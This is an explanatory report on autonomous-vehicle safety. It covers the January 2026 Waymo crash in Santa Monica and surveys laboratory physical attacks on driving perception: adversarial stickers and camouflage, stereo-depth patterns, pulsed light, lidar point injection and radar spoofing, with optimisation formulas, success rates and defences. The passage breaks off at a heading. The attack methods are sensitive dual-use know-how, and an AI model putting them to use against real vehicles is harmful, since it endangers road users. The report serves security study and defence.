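# Safety of autonomous vehicles against adversarial physical inputs: perception failures, collision-avoidance conflicts and the limits of testing

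## How a driverless car perceives, plans and brakes

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) sample the surroundings many times a second. Software uses this data to identify objects, lanes and signs. It then forecasts how the objects will move, chooses a path and a speed, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Companies such as Waymo already run driverless taxis in several American cities. Like any car, a driverless car can crash because a part breaks. It can also crash when every part works, because the software fails to handle a rare situation or because somebody has placed an object, marking or light in the road to mislead it.

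On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi with no safety driver struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the child crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, and the taxi braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front-right headlight. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. The company said the child had minor injuries. A person emerging from behind a stopped vehicle is an ordinary hazard of city driving, and the car has about a second to perceive the person, plan a response and brake.

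### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a car is passing a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it. The car's sensors cannot detect the pedestrian until some part of the person clears the van. Then a shoulder and a leg fill a few columns of pixels in the camera image, some laser pulses return from a new surface, and the radar may pick up a faint echo beside the van's much stronger one.

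The next step is detection. *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes how a neural network usually processes each camera image and outputs a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score for each object it detects. The car then works from this list of detections instead of the image. Because the software normally drops detections that score below a threshold, a half-hidden pedestrian can appear in several frames before the list includes her.

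A tracker then links detections across successive frames. *Self-Driving Cars* (Badue, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) surveys research vehicles and describes a typical architecture in which this subsystem calculates the position, orientation and velocity of the nearest moving obstacles. A single camera frame shows only where an obstacle is, so the tracker needs at least two frames to estimate its speed from images. A prediction step extends the track into the future, estimating, for example, whether a pedestrian will keep walking, stop or run.

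In Badue and colleagues' scheme, a behaviour selector picks a target position about five seconds ahead and the speed the car should have there. A motion planner then works out a sequence of commands (v, φ, Δt) to reach that target, each giving a speed, a steering angle and the time for which to hold them. An obstacle avoider alters the sequence if a collision threatens, typically by lowering the speed, and a controller converts the result into signals for the steering wheel, throttle and brakes. Meanwhile, other subsystems locate the car on a stored map and read traffic lights and lane markings. Badue and colleagues noted that there was little literature on the obstacle avoider, even though it must act when a pedestrian appears at short range. Their scheme is typical, but some newer systems merge several stages into a single learned model.

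Each stage treats the output of the previous stage as correct. Khan and colleagues call this a critical trust assumption, and it allows early errors to pass to later stages. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a smooth path through the place where she is standing, and the controller follows it accurately. Some errors are corrected along the way, because a tracker can keep track of an object through a frame or two in which the detector loses it. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level success (fooling one part, such as the detector) from system-level success (changing what the whole vehicle does).

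Delay matters as much as error. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second, so it travels another three-quarters of a metre for each tenth of a second between first detecting a hazard and starting to brake. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said that, by its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A small difference in timing could account for that result. If both the taxi and the human driver braked from 17 mph at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible rate for hard braking on a dry road, the formula v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is the starting speed, a the braking rate and d the distance, implies that the taxi had been braking for about 3.6 metres at contact and the human would have been braking for 1.3. A car at 17 mph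 covers the 2.3-metre difference in three-tenths of a second.

Waymo's comparison, which comes from the company's own model, concerns reaction and does not establish whether 17 mph was a sensible initial speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) opened a preliminary evaluation of the crash and recorded that it happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of these conditions, before needing to brake for anyone.

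### What cameras, lidar and radar measure and miss

Cameras are cheap and capture the fine detail and colour a car needs to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. A single image does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer depth from the image or from several cameras together. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques, lists night driving and glare from direct sunlight among the conditions in which cameras do badly.

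Lidar emits infrared laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after 133 billionths of a second has reflected off a surface 20 metres away. The returns from many pulses form a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each, from which software can read the pedestrian's shape and distance directly. Heavy rain and fog degrade the measurement, and the sensor costs more than a camera or a radar. Lidar can also pick up light sent by someone else, and Khan and colleagues note that such signals can add phantom points to the cloud.

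Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the sensor. Automotive units send out a signal of rising frequency, mix it with the echo, and calculate both values from the difference between the two. Radar keeps working in rain, fog and snow, but its picture is coarse. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates its angular resolution as low, compared with high for cameras and very high for lidar. Radar also measures speed only along the line of sight, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road returns nearly the same speed reading as the parked van beside her.

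### Combining the sensors

Because sensors have different weaknesses, most designers combine them, which is called sensor fusion. The main choice is when to combine their data. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data before it detects objects. It might project each lidar point onto the camera image, so that a patch of pixels has a distance, and then run one detector on the combined data. The detector can learn from faint evidence in both sensors at once, but the method needs heavy computation and precise knowledge of the sensors' relative positions and orientations.

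In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their finished lists of detected objects. Under a common matching rule described by Khan and colleagues, the software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and treats the two boxes as one object if their intersection over union (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) exceeds a threshold. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, so their intersection over union is one third. With a threshold of one half, the software would fail to match them even if both detectors had found the same pedestrian.

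A middle approach uses separate networks to extract features from each sensor and another network to combine them before the final detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most recent camera-radar models use this approach, while late fusion is easier to extend but aligns the two sensors less well.

However a car combines its sensor data, the designer has to decide what it does when the sensors disagree. Requiring both the camera and lidar detectors to report a pedestrian before the car brakes will miss more real pedestrians than accepting either report, but it will cause fewer stops for things that are not there. Khan and colleagues argue that an attacker can target this rule, turning the redundancy into a point of failure.

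### Driver assistance and automated driving

Cars with the same sensors and much the same software can differ greatly in who is responsible for the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and defines six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Both levels are driver assistance, in which a human still drives and supervises. The NTSB, in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, stresses that drivers who use partial automation must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any time.

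From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system that does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. When a Level 4 system cannot or should not continue the trip, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder. SAE International gives a ride-hailing car that works only within a fixed area as one example of Level 4. A Level 5 system would work on all roads and in all conditions, and NHTSA tells consumers that no car with such a system is on sale.

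Automatic emergency braking, now familiar from ordinary cars, does not count as driving automation under this scheme because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. At Levels 3 to 5, avoiding crashes is part of the automated driving system's job. This difference affects how far emergency-braking tests apply to robotaxis. A test in which an emergency brake fails to react to a dummy pedestrian evaluates a backup to an attentive human driver, and a robotaxi has no such driver on board.

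Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, such as types of road, weather, time of day and speed. SAE International's examples include a vehicle restricted to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Makers can limit the conditions in which a car drives, but they cannot list every event that may occur in those conditions. On a clear morning, a driverless taxi on a mapped street near a school may be well within its domain when a child runs out between two stopped cars.

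### Broken parts, edge cases and adversarial inputs

A radar failure or a computer crash is a fault in the ordinary engineering sense, and the usual remedies are self-monitoring and backup hardware. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 system loses a computing module, switches to a second one and uses it to reach a minimal risk condition.

An edge case is a rare situation that the designers or the training data did not adequately cover, such as a pedestrian in a bulky costume or a stop sign in a picture on the side of a bus. The network's output is wrong even though nothing has broken. The camera delivers a sharp image, and the network performs exactly the calculation that its training produced. A spare computer running the same network on the same image will produce the same wrong output. The system may not look for a safe place to stop, since it may have no sign that anything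 is wrong.

An adversarial physical input exploits the same kind of weakness on purpose. Somebody uses an object, a marking, a light or their own behaviour to make the car err. As with an edge case, the car can be working exactly as built. Edge cases arise by chance, so a fleet that drives long enough will meet even rare ones at roughly the rate they occur. But an attacker chooses the place and time and can repeat whatever worked, so a low rate of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones.

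Safety standards divide these hazards by cause, so engineers can miss a hazard that has more than one. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is insufficient, which includes most edge cases. It leaves faults to another series, ISO 26262, and excludes cybersecurity threats. A misleading sticker on a road sign involves both a performance insufficiency in the detector and a threat from the person who uses the sticker. If an engineering team handles these in separate departments, it could easily have nobody working on the combination.

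These failures can cause false braking, which is hard braking with no real hazard ahead, or missed braking, which is braking late or not at all for a real hazard. SAE International describes a harmless case similar to false braking, in which a driverless car stops for an object in its lane and a remote worker, looking through the cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. On a fast road with traffic close behind, a needless stop could cause a crash. Making a system less prone to either error tends to make it more prone to the other.

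### What an attacker knows, can touch and wants

Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. Without one, an attack's success rate means little, because almost any system fails against an attacker with unlimited access.

Attackers differ most in how much they know about the car's system. Some experiments assume an attacker who has the complete detector, including its parameters, and can compute which pattern will mislead it. Others assume one who can only watch how the car responds. In a transfer attack, which falls between the two, the attacker designs a pattern on a model he has and hopes it also works on the unknown model in the car. The least expert attacker needs no model and relies on a driverless car stopping for anyone who walks in front of it.

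In the physical attacks covered here, the attacker works from outside the car and does not tamper with its computers or wiring. The attacker places or alters things that the sensors measure, or sends light or radio signals at the sensors. This restriction makes an attack harder. A printed pattern, for example, has to work from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is, on a car that passes in a few seconds.

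An attacker can try to cause either of the two braking errors. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, which can lead to missed braking. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there, which can lead to false braking. Khan and colleagues' classification also includes attacks that make the system mistake one object for another, disrupt its tracking, or make it misread the lane. Misreading the lane threatens steering more than braking.

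### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers all of this, and results that seem to conflict often come from studies of different questions. Researchers may reliably fool a detector in a laboratory while a fleet using similar sensors has a good crash record. Both findings can be right if nobody has tried the attack on the fleet, or if later stages of the driving system keep the detector's error from causing a crash.

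| Evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attacks on sensors and detectors | Can an attacker make this component err, and under what conditions? | Would the car act on the error? |
| Tests on whole vehicles | Does the error reach the steering or the brakes? | How often would it happen in traffic? |
| Analysis and simulation of collision avoidance | Which braking rules cause crashes or invite exploitation? | Do real road users behave as the model assumes? |
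| Crash investigations | What happened in this crash, and in what order? | How common are such crashes? |
| Statistical theory | How many miles would support a given safety claim? | What is the actual crash rate? |
| Fleet crash records | How often do these cars crash, compared with human drivers? | What could a determined attacker do? |
| Scenario tests and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) | How does the system handle situations that somebody thought to list? | What about the situations that nobody listed? |

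## Laboratory attacks on cameras

Most attacks on a car's cameras exploit the neural network that interprets the images. Others corrupt an earlier step, such as comparing two cameras' images to measure distance or merging several exposures into one picture. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers tested individual components, and no vehicle acted on the errors.

### Why a printed pattern can mislead a network

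An image classifier is a long formula that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to convert the pixel values of an image into a score for each possible label. During training, software compares the scores with the correct labels and calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can keep the weights unchanged and use the same kind of calculation to find how each pixel should change to raise the score of a wrong label. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example.

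Small changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel changed by 0.01. Random changes would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. If every change had the same sign as its weight, the score would move by 10. Camera noise almost never matches the weights this way, so a network can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail on a constructed one. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is still no widely accepted explanation for why adversarial examples work.

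A sticker cannot change every pixel, so it makes large changes to a few pixels. People can see it, but they may take it for graffiti or dirt. The pattern means nothing to a person, unlike a written command on a sign, which targets driving models that can read text.

### Making the pattern survive distance, angle and light

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to stop working once the camera moves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recalls that this fragility led some researchers to dismiss physical attacks as a threat. The standard answer, expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker optimises the pattern for a whole range of views at once. In a common form, the problem is

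min over δ of E_t[L(f(t(x + M·δ)), y*)] + λ‖M·δ‖

where the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the image of the untouched object, and δ is the change to its pixels, which the attacker is looking for.
- M is a mask of zeros and ones the same size as the image. Multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel confines the change to the area where M is one.
- t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness.
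- f is the network, and y* is the label the attacker wants from it.
- L is the loss, a number that is small when the network's output is close to y*.
- E_t is the average over the random transformations.
- ‖M·δ‖ measures how large the visible change is, and λ sets how heavily that counts against the pattern.

For example, an attacker may want a network to classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45". Then x is a picture of the sign, y* is the speed-limit label, and the mask M has ones in a few small areas on the sign's face and zeros everywhere else. The software starts with an arbitrary δ, applies several random transformations to the altered sign and runs the network on each version. It averages the losses, computes how each pixel under the mask should change to lower that average, adjusts those pixels slightly and repeats.

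Averaging the loss over viewpoints favours patterns that work from every viewpoint, even if they are weaker from the best one. Let the loss L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the speed-limit label. A pattern that gives that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 from three viewpoints has an average loss of 0.88. A pattern that gives it 0.6 from all three has an average loss of 0.51, so the optimisation favours the second pattern.

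The attack's success depends on how well the random transformations match conditions on the road. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) supplemented synthetic transformations with photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. They also added a term to the formula to penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To hide an object, the attacker replaces L with the detector's confidence that an object is present and minimises it.

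### Early attacks on signs and lanes

Research on road-sign attacks began in earnest in 2017, with networks much simpler than those in a current driverless car. Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers, one for American signs (91% accurate on ordinary images) and one for German signs (95.7%). Black and white stickers resembling graffiti, placed on a real stop sign, made the American-sign classifier give the intended wrong label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against the German-sign classifier, the stickers worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames. The researchers had full access to both networks.

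Those classifiers received images that contained little except the sign, because the earlier team had cropped it from each video frame by hand, as Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *DARTS*. In the *DARTS* drive-by tests, software searched each frame for circular shapes and passed them to a classifier that took images of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers made some adversarial signs from ordinary traffic signs and others from logos or advertisements, reasoning that a network trained only on traffic signs cannot reliably handle anything else. They also printed signs behind ridged plastic, which shows one image to a driver and another to a camera at a different angle.

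*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Jia and colleagues, showed that adversarial signs can fool YOLO v5, a fast object detector. A car has to find a sign in a full frame before it can classify it, and for some years this had seemed to protect it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cited several studies that found adversarial signs no danger to object detectors. Jia and colleagues added blur and low resolution to the random transformations, to imitate a camera in a moving car, and placed the altered sign in many street scenes so that the pattern would not depend on one background. They then recorded more than 1,000 outdoor video clips, with over 100,000 frames, in sun, in cloud and at night. Hiding attacks, appearing attacks and two kinds of mislabelling all succeeded against the detector, and two of the four also fooled the sign recognition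 of a 2021 production car.

Lane keeping poses a different problem because the car's response changes the next image. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers a car along its lane. Fooling openpilot in one frame has almost no effect, because the steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which at 45 mph moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. The attack pattern therefore has to keep working from each new position the car steers into. To account for this, Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to compute what the camera would record after each steering error.

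The attack used a pattern that looked like a dirty repair patch on the road and left the painted lane lines unchanged. It counted as a success if it pushed the car out of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. On a motorway, this required a sideways shift of 0.735 metres. Across 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.903 seconds on average, or about 18 camera frames. The attacker had a copy of the system and recordings of the target road. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a sign classifier's error rate, because the tests measured the car's position.

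### Edge patches on signs

Stickers across the face of a sign are easy to notice, so Ji and colleagues confined their patches to a ring around the edge, covering on average less than a tenth of the image. They trained a second network to generate patches that matched the sign's colour and texture, and tested four classifiers on 265 images of Chinese traffic signs. With full access to the model and only digital images, the best success rates ranged from 80.08% to 91.95%.

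The attack was less effective once the patches were printed. The team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at angles of up to 15 degrees. The patches fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases. In transfer attacks on the other three classifiers, the rate was 43.3% to 51.7%. These rates probably overstate the method's effectiveness, because the test used cropped still photographs of the patches that had transferred best in the digital tests. Success also fell with distance even within that short range, though the small size of the prints may explain part of the drop. A car has to read a sign from much further away. The study is therefore better evidence of how inconspicuous a patch can be than of whether it would work on a street.

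### Camouflage against several cameras

Many newer systems merge the images from all the cameras around a car into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out like a map, before they detect anything. An attack that hides an object from such a system has to work from whatever direction the cameras view the object. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an existing patch that covered only part of a car. It had almost no effect, so they designed a pattern for the car's whole surface.

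The researchers used a driving simulator to produce pairs of scenes that were identical except that only one contained the target car. They then optimised the car's paint so that the grid with the car would resemble the grid without it. This failed at first because the car accounted for only about 3% of the grid, and irrelevant differences elsewhere dominated the calculation. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections, was 0.618 for a normally painted car and 0.612 for the camouflaged one. When the researchers compared only the region around the car, the score for the camouflaged car fell to 0.191.

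For a physical test, the researchers printed the pattern, covered a full-size Audi with it and collected 150 samples with a six-camera rig. The camouflage eliminated 49.6% of the detections that BEVFormer-base, the model used in the design, made when the car had its normal paint. For three models not used in the design, it eliminated between 42.1% and 64.4% of such detections. An older camouflage, designed against single-camera detectors, eliminated 29.5% to 42.8% across the four models.

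Lyu and colleagues scored each sample separately, while a working car tracks objects from frame to frame, so losing half of all detections does not mean that a car would fail to brake half the time. The effect also varied with position. In the simulator, the camouflaged car was almost undetectable from some positions, with a score of 0.001 in one case. From another position, 15 metres away, it scored 0.641, slightly above the overall average for normal paint. A car closing in on the camouflaged vehicle would probably detect it at some point, but tests with a moving car and a complete driving system would be needed to show whether it would do so early enough to stop.

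### False depth from repeated patterns

Some cars measure distance with stereo cameras, two cameras mounted side by side. For each point in the left image, software searches along the same row of the right image for the matching point. The sideways shift between the two points, called the disparity d, gives the distance z = bf/d, where b is the spacing of the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that precision declines with the square of the distance. In this example, a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by a little over a metre for an object 20 metres away, and can shift it by 10 metres or more for an object 60 metres away.

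Repeated stripes make stereo matching ambiguous. If a striped panel repeats every five pixels in the image, disparities of 10, 15 and 20 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres, all fit almost equally well. The software has to choose one. An attacker can try to push that choice toward a nearer or farther distance, which could cause false braking or missed braking.

In September 2026 a team led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi reported this weakness in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and learned models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as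 braking. The team tested the attack in simulation and with a real vehicle on a closed site. The announcement gives no success rates, so the attack's reliability is still unclear; the team will present the full study in November. Rampazzi also stressed that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error without an attacker.

Earlier work suggests that simple stripes have limits. In one example from *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plain repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. The area around a small patch presumably helps the software find the right match. *DepthVanish* then developed more structured patterns, and the Florida team likewise found that a small pattern can suffice if it is in the right position. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested patches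 from a ground vehicle that drove up to them and stopped two metres away, recording about 144 image pairs in each test. The vehicle carried no lidar, so the reference distances also came from stereo estimates. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a patterned surface to blend a whole object into the background in the depth estimate. It reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning when the textures were fed to a complete perception system.

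### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras handle scenes that are both very bright and very dark by taking several exposures in quick succession, some short and some long, and merging them into one high-dynamic-range image. This method assumes that the lighting stays the same. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsing lamp at cameras so that some exposures received much more of the extra light than others, and the software merged inconsistent pictures. The attack does not involve a neural network, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the camera's software or of any network that processes the image afterwards.

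The effect of pulsed light varied greatly between cameras. The researchers compared it with steady light of the same measured brightness. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of video frames were at least 80% darker under the pulses. On a home security camera, 33.7% were, and the pulses triggered that camera's response to poor visibility in all ten trials, while steady and randomly flashing lights never did. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures under the pulses. One camera that was not using high dynamic range, which merges exposures, also darkened by at least half in 27% of frames, so merging does not explain the whole effect.

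The driving test used a comma 3X, a dashboard device that runs openpilot, in a parked car with the lamp three metres in front of it. The area of the image containing a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 of 100 frames, and in the worst frame the cone lost 90.8% of its contrast with the background. A pedestrian became brighter and gained contrast with the background, although glare and a dark band obscured part of the road. When an obstacle was present, openpilot displayed a red, blocked path with the lamp off and no path under the pulses. Domeke and colleagues observed only the camera's images and the display, so they do not claim that detection or braking failed.

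Daylight and distance weaken the attack. In simulation, the strongest lamp darkened the image by 80.2% at night but changed it by only 3.5% during the day at the same distance, and the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. At 45 mph a car covers 10 metres in half a second. A roadside lamp would therefore have little time to affect a passing car, though a car waiting at a junction at night would be more exposed.

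### Defences and attackers who know about them

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels. In its full form the problem is

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + M·δ), y)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most damaging pattern for the current network, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Running an attack inside every training step makes training much slower, so engineers often use a fixed set of examples instead.

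Lyu and colleagues retrained models with 500 simulated samples of their camouflage. The average precision of BEVFormer-base recovered from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its level for normal paint. Smaller models gained less. One recovered from 0.285 to 0.479, against 0.721 before the attack, and another from 0.381 to 0.416, against 0.514. The researchers did not report designing a new camouflage against the retrained models. The recovery shows that a network can learn to cope with one known paint scheme, but an attacker would presumably switch to another. Sitawarin and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial versions of ordinary traffic signs and found that this defence was weaker against adversarial signs made from logos or other unrelated images than against those made from traffic signs.

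Input checks require less work because they leave the network unchanged. The simplest blur or compress each image to try to destroy the pattern. Against the camouflage, the strongest blur that Lyu and colleagues applied to the camera images raised average precision from 0.191 to 0.283, while barely lowering the score for normally painted cars. Smoothing the bird's-eye grid cut the score for normal cars to 0.482 and did not help with camouflaged ones. In their results, the heaviest JPEG compression reduced the score for the camouflaged car to 0.113, which contradicts their statement that severe compression can slightly weaken the attack. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who expected a blur could include it among the random transformations t and optimise the pattern to survive it.

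Checks that address a specific physical cause look more promising. Domeke and colleagues wrote software that compares the separate exposures before merging them and discards one that does not fit the others. In a simulated night-time test, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never discarded a clean one. The typical error in image brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The unoptimised software added 109 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 17 mph travels about 0.8 metres. The test was also easy because only the longest of three exposures was ever corrupted. An attacker who knew about the check might try to corrupt two. Rampazzi's team took a similar approach with stereo cameras, using software that detects repeated patterns and keeps the matching algorithm from selecting a wrong distance.

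Other defences, which Jia and colleagues also discuss, try to detect the patch itself. This is difficult because real signs carry stickers, dirt and graffiti that a detector can mistake for a patch. If a detector raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary signs, a car that passed 500 signs a day would get five false alarms daily, and since attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false. The car also needs a sensible response to an alarm, and braking for each one would let vandals stop traffic easily. An attacker with a copy of the detector can add its alarm score to the quantity the attack minimises, and so search for a pattern that fools both networks. This extra constraint should make the attack harder, but only a test against such an attacker can show by how much.

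*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) changes the signs instead, looking for designs that networks can still classify correctly when part of the surface is covered. The evaluation was stricter than most because it compared several attacks and reported accuracy against the most effective, a four-sticker version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The stickers were digital, so printing errors did not weaken them, and accuracy against real stickers should be at least as high. The drawback is that road authorities would have to replace signs, and human drivers would have to recognise the new ones.

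Checking the final image cannot restore information that never reached the sensor. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a stereo camera produced a streak that the software placed about 2 metres ahead, when the real surface was 21 metres away. Unlike the other attacks described here, this one requires the attacker to touch the car, but dirt or wear might cause similar streaks. The paper concludes that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optics as well as the depth estimate. Domeke and colleagues note that a lamp aimed at the camera leaves radar and lidar unaffected, so a car that has them may still detect a pedestrian or an obstacle, but it would still depend on the camera for signs, lane markings and traffic lights.

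## Laboratory attacks on lidar, radar and sensor fusion

A lamp or sticker that misleads a camera usually has no effect on lidar or radar, so an attacker trying to deceive a car with all three must mislead the other sensors too. Unlike cameras, lidar and radar send out a signal and time its echo, so a well-timed signal from another source can pass for that echo.

### False and missing returns

A lidar calculates distance as half the pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres, so the lidar records light that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the pulse is emitted as a point about 5 metres away. If another laser shines into the receiver at that moment, the lidar records a point in empty space. If the true reflection never arrives, or a stronger false one replaces it, a real surface loses a point. The object detector uses only these points, so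 it reports a false object when enough false points form a plausible arrangement, and it misses a real object that has lost most of its points.

Some attacks need no laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used cheap mirrors. A flat mirror deflects the lidar's pulse. If the pulse hits something and returns by the same route, the lidar records a point behind the mirror. If the pulse does not return, the lidar records nothing there. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves in the point cloud by blocking pulses. Shadows influence detectors even though detectors do not report them. The researchers created false shadows with materials that lidar measures poorly, and optimised their size and position to mislead the detector.

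Radar measures distance from the difference in frequency between its rising signal and the echo. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 20 metres away differs by 4 megahertz. An attacker who transmits a copy of the signal with a different delay can therefore change the apparent distance, and slight changes from one sweep to the next alter the apparent speed. Khan and colleagues list radar attacks that create phantom obstacles, hide real vehicles or falsify a vehicle's speed, so that a car ahead could seem to brake when it has not. Other attacks use reflective objects, such as items wrapped in metal foil. Only seven of the 48 studies in their review target radar alone, so much less is known about it than about cameras or lidar.

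### How sixty points became a car

Earlier researchers had injected up to ten false lidar points in a line. In the field's founding study, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether such points could make a driving system detect an obstacle. Working indoors with a VLP-16, a lidar with 16 lasers, they could inject about 100 points, about 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They then added the points to lidar recordings from streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the altered recordings.

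The attack failed at first. Apollo detected no obstacle when the team tried the recorded points unchanged, then in 100 directions, then in 100 random shapes. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a real car close in front returns around 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees.

The researchers then optimised the shape of the pattern, much as camera attackers optimise a sticker. Apollo divides the ground into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. For each cell, its network estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, O, and a confidence score, P. The attack minimises

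L = Σ (1 − P·O)·M

where the sum runs over all the cells and M is a weight that is largest at the spot where the attacker wants the false obstacle. Minimising L raises both scores around that spot. The software could only rotate the pattern around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, or stretch its height, because the laser could produce those changes physically. Ordinary optimisation kept getting stuck on poor solutions. Starting it from many different positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%, and with 60 points the rate was about 75%. Success meant that Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

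Sixty points were enough partly because Apollo's flat grid discards most information about height, which led the software to merge the false points with ordinary reflections from the road. One false obstacle made from 20 injected points contained 283 points in total. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* gives another reason, which should also apply to other detectors. Distant and half-hidden cars return few points, so a detector has to accept sparse groups of points as cars.

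Cao and colleagues next fed the altered data to Apollo's simulator. In one case, a false obstacle appeared just ahead of a car moving at 43 km/h, and Apollo stopped the car within a second. Braking that hard could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In the other case, a false obstacle kept a car waiting at a red light from moving after the light turned green, because Apollo by default needs at least 15 metres to steer around a stationary obstacle.

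The simulator had no vehicle physics, so the car did whatever the software planned. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires braking at about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. At 7 metres per second squared, the stop would take 1.7 seconds and about 10 metres. The result is good evidence that Apollo would decide to brake, but much weaker evidence of what would happen on a road. The attacker also had full access to Apollo's software, and the 300 test frames came from a single 30-second recording. Cao and colleagues acknowledged they had not shown that anyone could aim the laser precisely enough at a moving car.

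### Making real obstacles disappear

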